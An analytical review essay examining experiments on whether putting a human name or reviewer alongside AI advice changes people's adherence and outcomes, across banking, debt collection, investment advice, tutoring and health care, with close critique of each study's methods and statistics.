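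Yang and colleagues conclude that customers were not responding to a belief that bankers and AI complement each other. But customers may have believed that a banker is more accurate than an AI, whether or not the banker uses one. That belief is also a judgement about quality, and it would produce the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Participants in a later online experiment expected bankers to be right only about 65% of the time, significantly less than the AI's stated success rate of 70%, which the bank's customers had read. But the online participants were about 13 years younger on average than the customers, and they were judging bankers in general. People who still visit a branch may think more highly of the staff there.

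### What customers read about their adviser

The descriptions customers read differed in more than whether a bank manager was involved. Customers in the AI-only arm read that the AI had learned from more than 800,000 data points, that it used the same kind of technology as face recognition and self-driving cars, and that in a test it had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted. Customers in the Human-AI arm read all of this too, and also that the bank manager could add her own expertise to give "a more accurate risk assessment", that she always made the final decision, and that her commission gave her no reason to mislead them. Customers in the Human-only arm read that the manager had relied on the loan details and her experience, and were given the same assurance about her commission.

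The assurance about pay is the most serious problem. It addresses the obvious suspicion that anyone giving advice at a bank is trying to sell something. It also gives customers a reason to believe the advice, so it could work by the central route. Customers in the AI-only arm read that the AI had been developed to help them, but nothing about whether anyone profited when they invested. Customers in both human arms received the assurance, so comparing those arms can't show how much it mattered.

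The promise of greater accuracy is less of a concern, because only participants in the Human-AI arm read it, and they followed the advice no more often than those in the Human-only arm.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could have affected the result, but say they wanted to describe each adviser as a bank realistically would. Customers rarely ask a banker for her accuracy rate, for example. The differences still limit what other banks can learn from the experiment. A bank whose advisers earn more when customers invest could not honestly give the same assurance, and might not see the same rise in adherence.

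### The same advice under two labels

The online experiment, which the team ran in the summer of 2024, removed most of these differences. The team recruited 100 German-speaking participants through Prolific, a paid-study website, and analysed the answers of 87. Participants saw the same ten loans as the bank's customers and decided before and after receiving advice. Everyone received the bankers' majority advice, but the AI-only group believed it came from an AI. Both groups read descriptions of similar length, with no mention of commission, and learned that their adviser was right in about 70% of cases.

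Participants followed the advice 7.1 percentage points more often when they thought a banker had the final say (standard error 3.0, 95% confidence interval about 1 to 13). A simple comparison of the two groups, 71% against 65%, fell just short of statistical significance. The effect is about half the size of the effect in the branches, but both estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference. Removing the assurance about pay may have weakened the effect, as may replacing a customer's own bank with an anonymous adviser on a website.

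The experiment's result is less secure because the team excluded some participants after they had received advice. At the end, it asked participants to say who had advised them and excluded those who answered wrongly, seven from the AI-only group and three from the Human-AI group. In the branches, the team had excluded people only for answers they gave before seeing any advice. Excluding people for what they do after being randomised can make the groups differ, and here it could have made the estimate too high or too low.

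The payment rule is also puzzling. Participants received £2 for taking part, and each loan came with a stake worth 75 pence. According to the paper, they earned a bonus if the payoff from one randomly chosen decision was more than the £2 fee. Under the payoff rule used in the branches, even the most profitable loan would have turned 75 pence into £1.73, so nobody could have earned a bonus. Yang and colleagues may have described the rule imprecisely, but at best the stakes were small.

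The online experiment does have one clear advantage, which the paper doesn't discuss, in that the Human-AI and AI-only arms received identical advice on all ten loans, including three where the advice was wrong. In the branches, the two arms received identical advice on only four loans, and it was right on all four. If the banker's label had no effect on the three online loans with wrong advice, it must have raised adherence by about 10 points on the other seven to produce the average of 7.1.

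In the online results, adherence rose by 8.9 points (standard error 4.4) on the six loans that the advice rated as riskier and by 3.7 points (4.6) on the other four. The difference between these estimates could easily be chance. But all three wrong recommendations were for riskier loans, so half of the advice was wrong in the only group with a significant effect. If the label raised adherence only to the three correct recommendations in that group, it must have done so by an average of nearly 18 points.

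This gives some reason to suspect that a banker's name also makes bad advice more persuasive, though separate estimates for right and wrong recommendations would be much better evidence. Such an effect would matter for what people earn. Under the branch experiment's payoff rule, following the advice on the six riskier loans paid about 13 euros less per 100 staked than doing the opposite. Across all ten loans, following it paid about 11 euros more, so a 7.1-point rise in adherence on every loan would have been worth less than one euro per 100 staked.

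### Comfort or competence?

Yang and colleagues argue that the banker's label made people more likely to follow the advice mainly by raising emotional trust, the comfort people feel in relying on an adviser. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case emotional trust.

This pattern appeared only among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions. For people whose uncertainty was one standard deviation above average, the path through emotional trust added 4.0 percentage points to adherence (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.6). For people one standard deviation below average, the estimate was −1.5 points and not significant. This fits the theory, under which the peripheral route should matter more to people who are unsure.

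However, emotional trust explains little of the average effect. Holding it constant reduced the label's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, which leaves more than four-fifths unexplained. For a participant of average uncertainty, the label did not significantly raise emotional trust. Its estimated effect on cognitive trust, which concerns the adviser's expertise, was slightly larger (0.34 points on the rating scale, against 0.31) but also not significant. These results do not seem to support the paper's claim that the effect is "primarily driven" by emotional trust.

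The result for uncertain participants is also fragile. The team tested whether uncertainty changed the label's effect on five outcomes: cognitive trust, emotional trust, disappointment with the adviser's accuracy, willingness to give up control, and shared responsibility. The change was significant only for emotional trust. Even if uncertainty changed none of these effects, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

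The way the team measured trust makes the comparison even harder. They asked about it after participants had made their final decisions, so some people may have reported trusting the adviser because they had just followed the advice. They also dropped one of the three questions on each kind of trust, partly because a German speaker found the translations ambiguous. The two remaining questions on cognitive trust correlated less strongly (0.50) than the two on emotional trust (0.72). A noisier measure is less likely to reveal an effect, so the test was biased towards finding that emotional trust matters and cognitive trust doesn't.

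The remaining questions on emotional trust asked whether participants felt "comfortable" and "content" relying on the adviser, and the dropped one asked whether they felt "secure". Even a perfect measure of comfort might not separate the two routes, because comfort can depend on how competent the adviser seems. For example, a patient may feel comfortable with a surgeon because she thinks he is competent, and she would stop feeling comfortable if she learned that many of his patients had died.

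Participants' own expectations are more direct evidence that they thought about quality. Before they knew who would advise them, they expected a banker with an AI to be right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for an AI alone, so they did think the two complement each other. Yang and colleagues discount this evidence because controlling for these expectations barely changed the label's effect.

That check can't show whether expectations explain the label's effect. The labels were assigned at random, so both groups have the same expectations on average. Controlling for expectations therefore wouldn't reduce the label's effect, even if every participant followed the label only because they expected more from a banker with an AI. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, is whether the label mattered more to people who expected a larger advantage from the banker.

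A stronger argument for the peripheral route is that all participants were told their adviser was right 70% of the time, so those who believed it had no reason to think the banker was more accurate. But they may not have fully believed it, or they may have thought a banker would at least avoid the most expensive mistakes.

The evidence gives least support to the idea that people follow advice backed by a human because they want someone to share the blame. Only 17% of participants said the adviser bore any responsibility for their decisions. The share was about 14 percentage points higher when the advice carried the banker's label, but the estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be zero.

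### When people prefer the AI's name

Other experiments suggest that people can still expect one adviser to be better after being told that both are equally good. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave participants identical advice on four tasks, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. They told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate.

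| Task | Adviser most participants thought was better | Gain in accuracy with a human label (points) | Gain in accuracy with an AI label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI (67%) | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Recognising a city | AI (62%) | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Guessing income from census data | AI (66%) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Spotting sarcasm | Human (80%) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

On each task, participants changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as coming from the source most of them thought was better at that task. Once they decided to use the advice, the label made little difference to how they used it. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the human advisers were ordinary people, not professionals. But we would expect this pattern if people respond to a label partly because of what they think it reveals about the quality of the advice. On three of the tasks, labeling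 the advice as coming from a person would have left participants worse off.

In the sarcasm task, labeling the advice as human made people use it more often but did not make them more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the advice itself, which was wrong on more questions in this task than in the others.

### A doctor's name on medical advice

People tend to prefer medical advice from a human, and they trust a doctor working with an AI less than a doctor alone. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 participants scenarios in which patients received identical medical advice from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow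 it. The bias may therefore work both through doubts about the advice's content and through a perceived lack of empathy.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar reaction among 1,276 adults, who were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI. Their average rating was 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when the doctor used it only for administration, and 3.16 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. Software that handles paperwork seems unlikely to make a doctor's diagnoses worse, so people may partly have been reacting to the mention of AI itself.

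These studies show that mentioning an AI can make a human adviser less appealing, but a clinic that already plans to use an AI needs to know whether adding a doctor would make patients more willing to follow the AI's advice. Experiments by the marketing researchers Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge come closer to answering this. Participants resisted medical AI partly because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision, but it also disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. People may therefore want a doctor partly because they want attention to their own case, which a clinic could also offer in other ways.

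*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) explains that people weigh their resistance against other features of a service rather than simply refusing medical AI. A patient might accept an AI without a doctor if it were more accurate or cheaper. NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, nevertheless advises health providers to have physicians "verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations. Endorsement without verification might be enough to win patients' trust, which is what Green worries about.

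The source of advice may also matter less than whether the advice seems intuitive. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, participants found advice more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than from an AI, but its intuitiveness made a bigger difference. Advice is most useful when it corrects a mistaken belief, but such advice is likely to seem counterintuitive, so attributing it to a nurse might not be enough to get people to follow it.

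### What people do with AI advice

Most of these medical results come from people rating imaginary situations. Customers making real purchases have reacted much more strongly. In *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers weren't told it was a chatbot. Luo and colleagues report that telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

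Customers who knew about the chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, so both routes may again have contributed. The reaction was weaker when customers learned about it later in the call or already had experience with AI. The experiment is several years old, and more people have that experience now. It also measured sales, not whether customers benefited, and if the product was poor, disclosure protected them.

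People can readily follow AI advice without any human behind it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two recommendations they knew came from an AI (OpenAI's language models had produced both in 2024) and could change their choices. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway.

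One recommendation was aggressive and the other conservative, and about 37% of the difference between them showed up in people's final portfolios. By contrast, the AI's advice on the savings bank's four comparable loans had no net effect on customers. The two tasks are too different for us to tell why the results differed. Choi and colleagues also had no group with a human adviser, so we don't know whether a pension expert's name would have raised the 37% or made no difference.

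The results also show why adherence is a poor measure of benefit. The aggressive recommendation gave people higher expected returns but also more risk, and it made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, the extra return they could expect for each unit of risk.

### Being the human in the loop

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people chose an algorithm more often when they could adjust its recommendations, but they provided the oversight themselves. The participants were 292 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, who predicted other people's scores on a maths test using an estimate from a statistical model or another person.

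A student who adjusts an estimate is doing the banker's job, so she knows exactly how much checking took place. A bank customer has to guess how much the banker checked, and may give her too much or too little credit. To test how customers respond, Sele and Chugunova would have needed to offer the students estimates that somebody else had reviewed. The human estimates also came from members of the American public, so the students' preference for the model is weak evidence of how they would treat a professional.

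The experiment is more useful as evidence about reviewers. Sele and Chugunova (2024) report that the students were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Students who could make adjustments were more confident in their predictions. If bankers react the same way, they may sound most confident when customers have the least reason to follow their advice.

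### When the AI can make its own case

The savings bank's AI was at a disadvantage in persuading customers because it produced only a rating and a recommendation. Customers followed its advice more when a banker's name was attached, but a conversational AI might achieve much of that increase by itself, because it can give reasons, answer objections and adapt its wording to a nervous customer.

There is now good evidence that AI systems can persuade people without human help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and other experts, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money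 for a charity as professional fundraisers.

AI's advantage seems to have come from its ability to produce more information, faster. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Supplying more facts sounds like the central route to persuasion, although a long list of facts can also impress people who don't examine any of them.

A banker's name may still matter. These experiments compared whole conversations, in which the AI and the humans wrote different things, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing who wrote them. All the conversations were in text, where a human can't rely on her face, her voice or a long acquaintance. Giving to charity also differs from risking one's own savings. In the pension experiment, adding a short explanation to the AI's recommendation had no detectable effect on how far people followed it. More information therefore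 doesn't always persuade, though people couldn't ask questions about this explanation as they could in a conversation.

If conversational AI does raise adherence by itself, a_A goes up and the banker can add less by persuasion. With a_A at 65%, a_H at 70% and advice worth 10 euros, for example, her name would add only 0.50 euros per customer, a third of the 1.50 euros it added when adherence rose from 50% to 65%. A more persuasive AI would also get more people to follow its mistakes, so the banker's ability to catch them would become more valuable, and a bank that now keeps her mainly to reassure customers would need her to be a better reviewer.

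Customers may also consult their own AI. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants played a forecasting game in which they could receive recommendations from several sources. When they saw advice from both an organisation's AI and a personal one, they used both but gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first guess. A client could similarly check a banker's advice against a personal AI.

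That could give the banker a reason to exaggerate. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser who expects a client to consult a personal AI shifts her recommendation to offset the AI's. Suppose a banker thinks a client should hold 40% of his savings in shares, but expects his AI to suggest 20%. If he averages the two, she can get him to 40% by recommending 60%. But if he trusts her and never asks the AI, he will hold 60%, far more than she thinks he should.

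## Consumer outcomes in investing, debt collection, tutoring and health care

Following a banker's advice more often doesn't necessarily leave customers better off. To find out whether it does, researchers have to track people afterwards and record, for example, whether they stayed invested, repaid a debt or learned the maths. Several studies have done this in working services, but they make different comparisons. Some compare an AI and a human working together against the AI alone, the comparison that shows whether the human helps. Others compare the combination against a human alone, or an AI against a human.

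| Comparison | Service | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI then human, against AI alone | Collecting small debts, China | Share of the late payment collected after a year | About 5 points higher with the human |
| Better against worse human advisers, with the same AI | Investment management, US | Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% against 86.8% |
| AI then human, against human alone | Collecting larger debts, China | Share of the late payment collected after a year | 0.7 points lower with the AI |
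| AI supervised by a tutor, against a tutor alone | Maths tutoring, UK | First question right on the next topic | 66.2% against 60.7% |
| Tutor with AI suggestions, against a tutor alone | Tutoring, US | Pupils who mastered a topic | 4 points higher with the AI |
| Clinician with AI, against a clinician alone | Primary care, Kenya | Patients who did not feel better | 3.8% against 4.3% |
| AI alone, against human alone | Diabetes prevention, US | Patients who met a health goal after a year | 31.7% against 31.9% |
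| AI alone, against human alone | Eye screening, Rwanda | Patients who attended a referral | 51.5% against 39.6% |

Unlike the savings-bank experiment, none of these studies randomised whether a professional reviewed the AI's advice. Such trials still appear to be rare in 2026, because researchers have mostly randomised the AI instead. The trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, more than half of them medical, gave or withheld an algorithm's help. Taking a professional away from patients or pupils can be harder to justify than giving her a new tool.

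### When a human takes over from the AI

The closest evidence to a direct test comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender whose AI phoned people who had missed a payment. The AI spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script.

The lender assigned debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal to the AI and almost never moved them to a human. Human callers took over slightly larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so any difference in their repayment rates is probably due to who phoned them. The AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above the cutoff, so the study mostly compares an AI alone with an AI followed by a human, although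 Choi, Huang and colleagues present it as a comparison of AI and human callers.

Their measure is the amount collected as a share of the late payment, with money collected later counting for less. On this measure, the debts left to the AI were 9 percentage points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. Both gaps were significant at the 1% level.

The early part of the gap is hard to explain. It was 4 points on the first day of calls, when humans phoned only about a fifth of the borrowers with larger debts. If the difference in callers were the only cause, humans would have had to collect about 20 points more than the AI that day, which is more than twice the gap in an experiment the lender ran on larger debts. Borrowers with small debts may respond unusually well to a human, or something else may change at the cutoff.

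The human callers also phoned borrowers two to four times as often as the AI did in the first 25 days. After taking over, they were more likely to phone borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. On the tenth day, the share of calls going to these contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. Some of the human advantage therefore probably came from embarrassing borrowers in front of relatives and colleagues.

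It isn't clear that borrowers gained. Paying sooner saved them little in late charges, which averaged 0.7% of the overdue amount. Avoiding default mattered more, because after 90 days the lender reported borrowers to credit agencies and never lent to them again. But some may have paid by borrowing from relatives, as the callers sometimes suggested, or by going without things they needed. The study measures what the lender collected, so it shows that human callers were more persuasive, but not whether V, the value of doing what the callers asked, was positive.

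### Better and worse advisers with the same AI

In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025), Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues use records from 2014 to 2018 to study the value of human advisers in a hybrid investment service where every client had one. *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. Fiona Greig, the first author, works at Vanguard.

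An algorithm chose each client's portfolio. A human adviser explained the plan, completed the sign-up, kept in touch afterwards and could help with matters such as tax and debt. The service paired new clients with advisers based on when both were free for a first call and how many clients each adviser already had. It did not consider how good advisers were at keeping clients. The pairing was therefore close to random, and the clients of different advisers looked similar before they joined. Even the largest differences, in age, sex and how long they had held an account, were small.

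The team scored each adviser by the share of her clients who stayed with the service. When studying a client, they left him out of his adviser's score, because otherwise his own decision to leave would have helped classify her as a bad adviser. They then split the advisers at the median score.

After three years, 90.6% of the clients of high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% for low-retention advisers. Clients of low-retention advisers left at a rate of 0.47% a month, and clients of high-retention advisers left at a rate 0.13 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.17).

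The advisers mattered more when investments lost money. After a month of losses, the share of clients leaving each month rose from about 0.45% to 0.58% for low-retention advisers, but stayed at about 0.35% for high-retention ones.

High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers, mostly because they arranged extra meetings. Low-retention advisers met their clients more when markets were bad, but by then many clients may already have lost confidence. Clients of low-retention advisers spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401, and those who left were more likely to say they wanted to manage their own money.

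This fits the idea in *Money Doctors* that clients pay advisers partly for peace of mind. Greig and colleagues also think that good advisers teach clients what to expect from the algorithm, but their evidence for this is inconsistent. Their introduction says the choice of adviser matters more for newer clients, who have had less time to learn from experience. In their regressions, however, good advisers did more to keep longer-enrolled clients from leaving after a loss (0.19 points a month, against 0.12 for newer clients).

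The study gives good evidence that a human can affect what clients do even when an algorithm picks the investments. It can't show whether clients would leave more often without an adviser. The low-retention advisers may have kept more clients than the service would have kept without them, or fewer. It also can't show whether advisers persuade people to join, because everyone had to meet one before joining. The two kinds of adviser took on new clients at similar rates.

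### What staying was worth

Having a better adviser did not significantly change clients' portfolios or their returns while they were enrolled, so any financial gain would have come from keeping them in the service. Enrolled clients earned about 0.21% a month, or roughly 2.5% a year, more than people who managed their own money. Over the first three years, a high-retention adviser kept an average of about 1.6 more of every 100 clients enrolled at any one time. Multiplying the yearly difference in returns by this difference in enrollment gives a gain of about 0.04% of savings a year, or $300 for a client with the average balance of $758,378.

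Even that may be too high, because people who sign up for such a service could differ from those who don't in ways that affect their returns.

Greig and colleagues estimate a much larger benefit. In their model, a client with a low-retention adviser would need a payment worth 9.6% of her initial wealth to be as well off as with a high-retention one. About nine-tenths of this comes from flow utility, which is whatever clients get from being enrolled apart from investment returns, such as help with tax or a feeling of being looked after.

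The team inferred the value of these benefits from how rarely clients left, without asking them directly. By this reasoning, even clients of low-retention advisers valued being enrolled as much as an extra return of 4.8% a year, about sixteen times the 0.3% fee that the team assumes. Some clients may value their adviser that highly, but the model cannot distinguish them from clients who never got round to leaving, and inertia is common among savers.

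The estimated difference between the two kinds of adviser, 0.3% a year, is also imprecise. Its standard error would be about 0.24% if the two underlying estimates were independent. The evidence that better advisers keep more clients is therefore much stronger than the evidence that clients gain 9.6% of their wealth from it.

### Can a human repair what the AI did?

The Chinese lender also ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan. Each month it randomly selected a tenth of these debts. The AI phoned the borrowers in half of these cases for four days before human callers took over, while humans phoned the rest from the start. The comparison shows the effect of adding an AI to human work, and whether human callers can make up for a poor start by the AI.

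By the fifth day after the due date, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less from borrowers the AI had phoned than from those humans had phoned. Human callers took over from the AI the next day and closed most of the gap, which shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. It was still 0.7 points after a year.

Choi, Huang and colleagues found that, on the first call each borrower answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with an AI caller than with a human one. The share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers also broke their promises to the AI more often. Many people dislike breaking a promise to another person, and they may not feel that they owe software anything.

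Pressure from relatives doesn't explain this gap. From April 2022, neither the AI nor the human callers phoned emergency contacts before the fifth day, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less over its first three days of calls (95% confidence interval about 8.6 to 10.2). The number of calls also seems to explain little of the gap. Human callers who waited less time between calls collected more, but the team estimates that this accounts for less than 2 points of the AI's 9-point shortfall on the first day.

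The AI's calls seem to have had a lasting effect on whether borrowers paid the lender on time. Those it had phoned were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of caller may have affected borrowers themselves, since repeated late payments could damage their credit.

The team checked whether any bad first call would have the same effect by looking at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human. The lender collected less from them at first too, but the difference soon disappeared. However, these calls reduced first-day collections by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, compared with 9 for the AI. Choi, Huang and colleagues accept that an equally ineffective human might have done as much lasting harm.

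The AI in these calls dates from 2021 and 2022, and a current system could hold a far more natural conversation. One version, upgraded during the study, collected 3 points more in the first five days than an earlier version. But the human callers who took over then collected less, because the borrowers who were easier to collect from had already paid, so the total stayed about the same.

An AI can also help collect debts without speaking to borrowers. In a Dutch field experiment whose abstract Boltz (2024) reposted, an algorithm that decided which borrowers to phone brought in more repayments with fewer calls than human officers making the same decisions. The algorithm learned partly from notes that collectors had written about borrowers. Together with the Chinese results, this suggests that a lender might do best to let software choose whom to call and have people make the calls.

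### Tutors who check an AI's messages

Schools are more like the savings bank, because a professional can read an AI's advice before a pupil sees it. Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi tested this arrangement in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Their seven-week trial in 2025 included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools.

Pupils worked through maths questions on Eedi's website. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the site offered help. Researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a hint written in advance and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a language model that Google had adapted for teaching. A human tutor read everything LearnLM wrote and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

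| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints at helping pupils correct their mistakes. The results on the next topic matter most, because pupils answered that question without help. On that question, the supervised AI was 5.5 points ahead of the human tutors, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. (A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the team's starting assumptions.) The team estimates a 93.6% chance that the supervised AI was better and calls this "a clear advantage". The result is encouraging, but a trial of this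 size could easily produce such a gap even if the true difference were close to zero.

Pupils couldn't see whether a tutor was writing her own messages or checking an AI's, and their consent forms said only that tutors might use AI. The difference between the two kinds of chat therefore came from the messages and not from a source label, so the experiment tests how advice is produced. It also tests what the AI adds to a tutor. It can't show how much the tutors' supervision helped, because no group chatted to LearnLM unsupervised. The team had decided that the risks of AI in schools were serious enough for a tutor to check every message.

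The tutors' edits give some idea of what they contributed. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged. A later review of the other 926 found five factual errors and nothing harmful, which suggests the tutors had very few mistakes to catch.

But 44.3% of the tutors' edits, about 410 messages, changed the pace of the conversation. LearnLM had been told to ask questions instead of giving answers, and it often kept asking after a pupil had understood or had lost patience. Tutors edited these messages to let the pupil move on. About 180 other edits changed the tone, for instance by greeting a pupil whom the tutor had helped before. One tutor said the AI's emojis seemed fake to pupils.

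These edits may have kept some pupils from giving up, in which case LearnLM would have done worse unsupervised. They may also have made no difference, or even cut short some useful questions. Tutors judged each message by whether they would be happy to send it themselves, but a message can fall short of that standard and still teach well. Sending a random share of the drafts unedited would have helped to show what effect the edits had.

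Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the AI. If they used these methods in their own chats, the trial understated how much the AI helped. Each pupil could also have both kinds of tutor from one session to the next, so the results don't show what a year with either kind would do.

### AI that advises the professional

In other services, the AI advises only the professional, who decides what to pass on. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot*, a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils in the United States. The AI suggested replies to tutors during live online chats. Pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic (p < 0.01), and the gain was 9 points for pupils of low-rated tutors.

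The larger gain for weaker tutors is consistent with the AI mainly supplying skill that they lacked. It is unclear whether their pupils would have learned as much from the AI's suggestions alone, because neither this trial nor the British one had a group that received the suggestions without a tutor.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave some of its clinicians an AI that checked their notes during visits and warned them of possible errors. OpenAI, whose model the AI used, worked on the study with Penda. The study covered 39,849 visits. In a sample of records reviewed by physicians, clinicians with the AI made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

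Patients' reports differed much less between the groups. In the AI group, 3.8% said they did not feel better afterwards, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a worthwhile improvement in treatment might help too few patients for the study to detect it. Some of the errors may also have been harmless. A clinic that measured only errors would have concluded that the AI clearly helped its patients, but the patients' reports neither confirm nor rule that out.

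In this case the roles are reversed, with the clinician giving the advice and the AI checking it. If a clinic needs a second opinion mainly to catch slips, software may suit this work better than a tired colleague because it can read every record in full. The clinician keeps the final say because she can ignore the software's warnings.

### Choosing between an AI and a human

Some services might not need a human at all. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) tested this by randomly referring 368 American adults at high risk of diabetes to either a programme with remote human coaches or an app. The app's AI used each person's weight and activity data to decide what encouragement to send and when.

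After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had met a combined goal based on weight, exercise and blood sugar. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points, and they ruled out any larger than 8.2. But they couldn't rule out a shortfall of 8 points, which would mean that a quarter fewer people met the goal.

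More people started the AI programme than human coaching (93.4% against 82.7%), and more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%). An app is available at any hour without an appointment. Since the AI group finished more often but did no better, human coaching may have been worth more to those who completed it. In the notation used for advice, the AI would then have had a higher a and a lower V. But the people who completed one programme may differ from those who completed the other, and finishing a course of coaching is not the same as continuing to use an app.

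A trial in Rwanda found that AI screening could get more diabetic patients to a specialist (Mathenge et al., 2022, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake in a Low-Resource Setting*). The AI checked photographs for eye damage and gave patients a result while they were still at the clinic. Patients in the comparison group waited several days for a human to examine their photographs. Of the 136 patients in the AI group who needed a referral, 51.5% attended it, compared with 39.6% of the 139 in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 24 percentage points.

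Speed is the most likely reason, because patients who learned of the problem on the spot could make plans before they went home. A human examiner who gave results just as quickly might have done equally well, but the clinics would have needed one on hand all day. If a clinic adds a human check to such an AI and patients have to wait for it, some of them may never come for treatment, and the check would have to prevent enough mistakes to make up for that.

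AI may influence people's investment choices more than human advisers do, for better or worse. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better whatever happened. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who were paid to persuade moved people in the same directions, but significantly less.

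If a bank's chatbot promoted each fund half the time, customers would choose correctly about 5 percentage points less often than with no advice. The chatbot persuaded participants just as well when they were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

### What the human costs

Most of these studies include little data on staff time, though a small benefit may not justify the cost of staff. The best figures come from debt collection. The lender paid its early callers about 1.2 yuan for each minute on the phone, plus 0.5% of what they collected. The average late payment was 1,128 yuan, so the 0.7 percentage points the lender permanently lost by starting with the AI would come to about 8 yuan per debt, or roughly a dollar.

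Human callers' wages offset much of this small difference. After subtracting wages, Choi, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference after a year between starting with the AI and using humans throughout when all debts were weighted equally. When larger debts were given more weight, using humans throughout still yielded more, by 0.39% of the amount overdue (p = 0.03). Leaving the smallest debts entirely to the AI also had no significant cost to the lender after about eight months. These figures exclude the cost of developing the AI and of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers.

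It makes sense, then, to reserve human effort for the cases where the most is at stake. A call about a small debt takes about as long as a call about a large one but recovers less. Similarly, if a banker's ten-minute review of a recommendation improves the outcome by 1%, a customer with 100,000 euros gains 1,000 euros, while a customer with 500 euros gains 5 euros, which wouldn't cover the banker's wages for those ten minutes.

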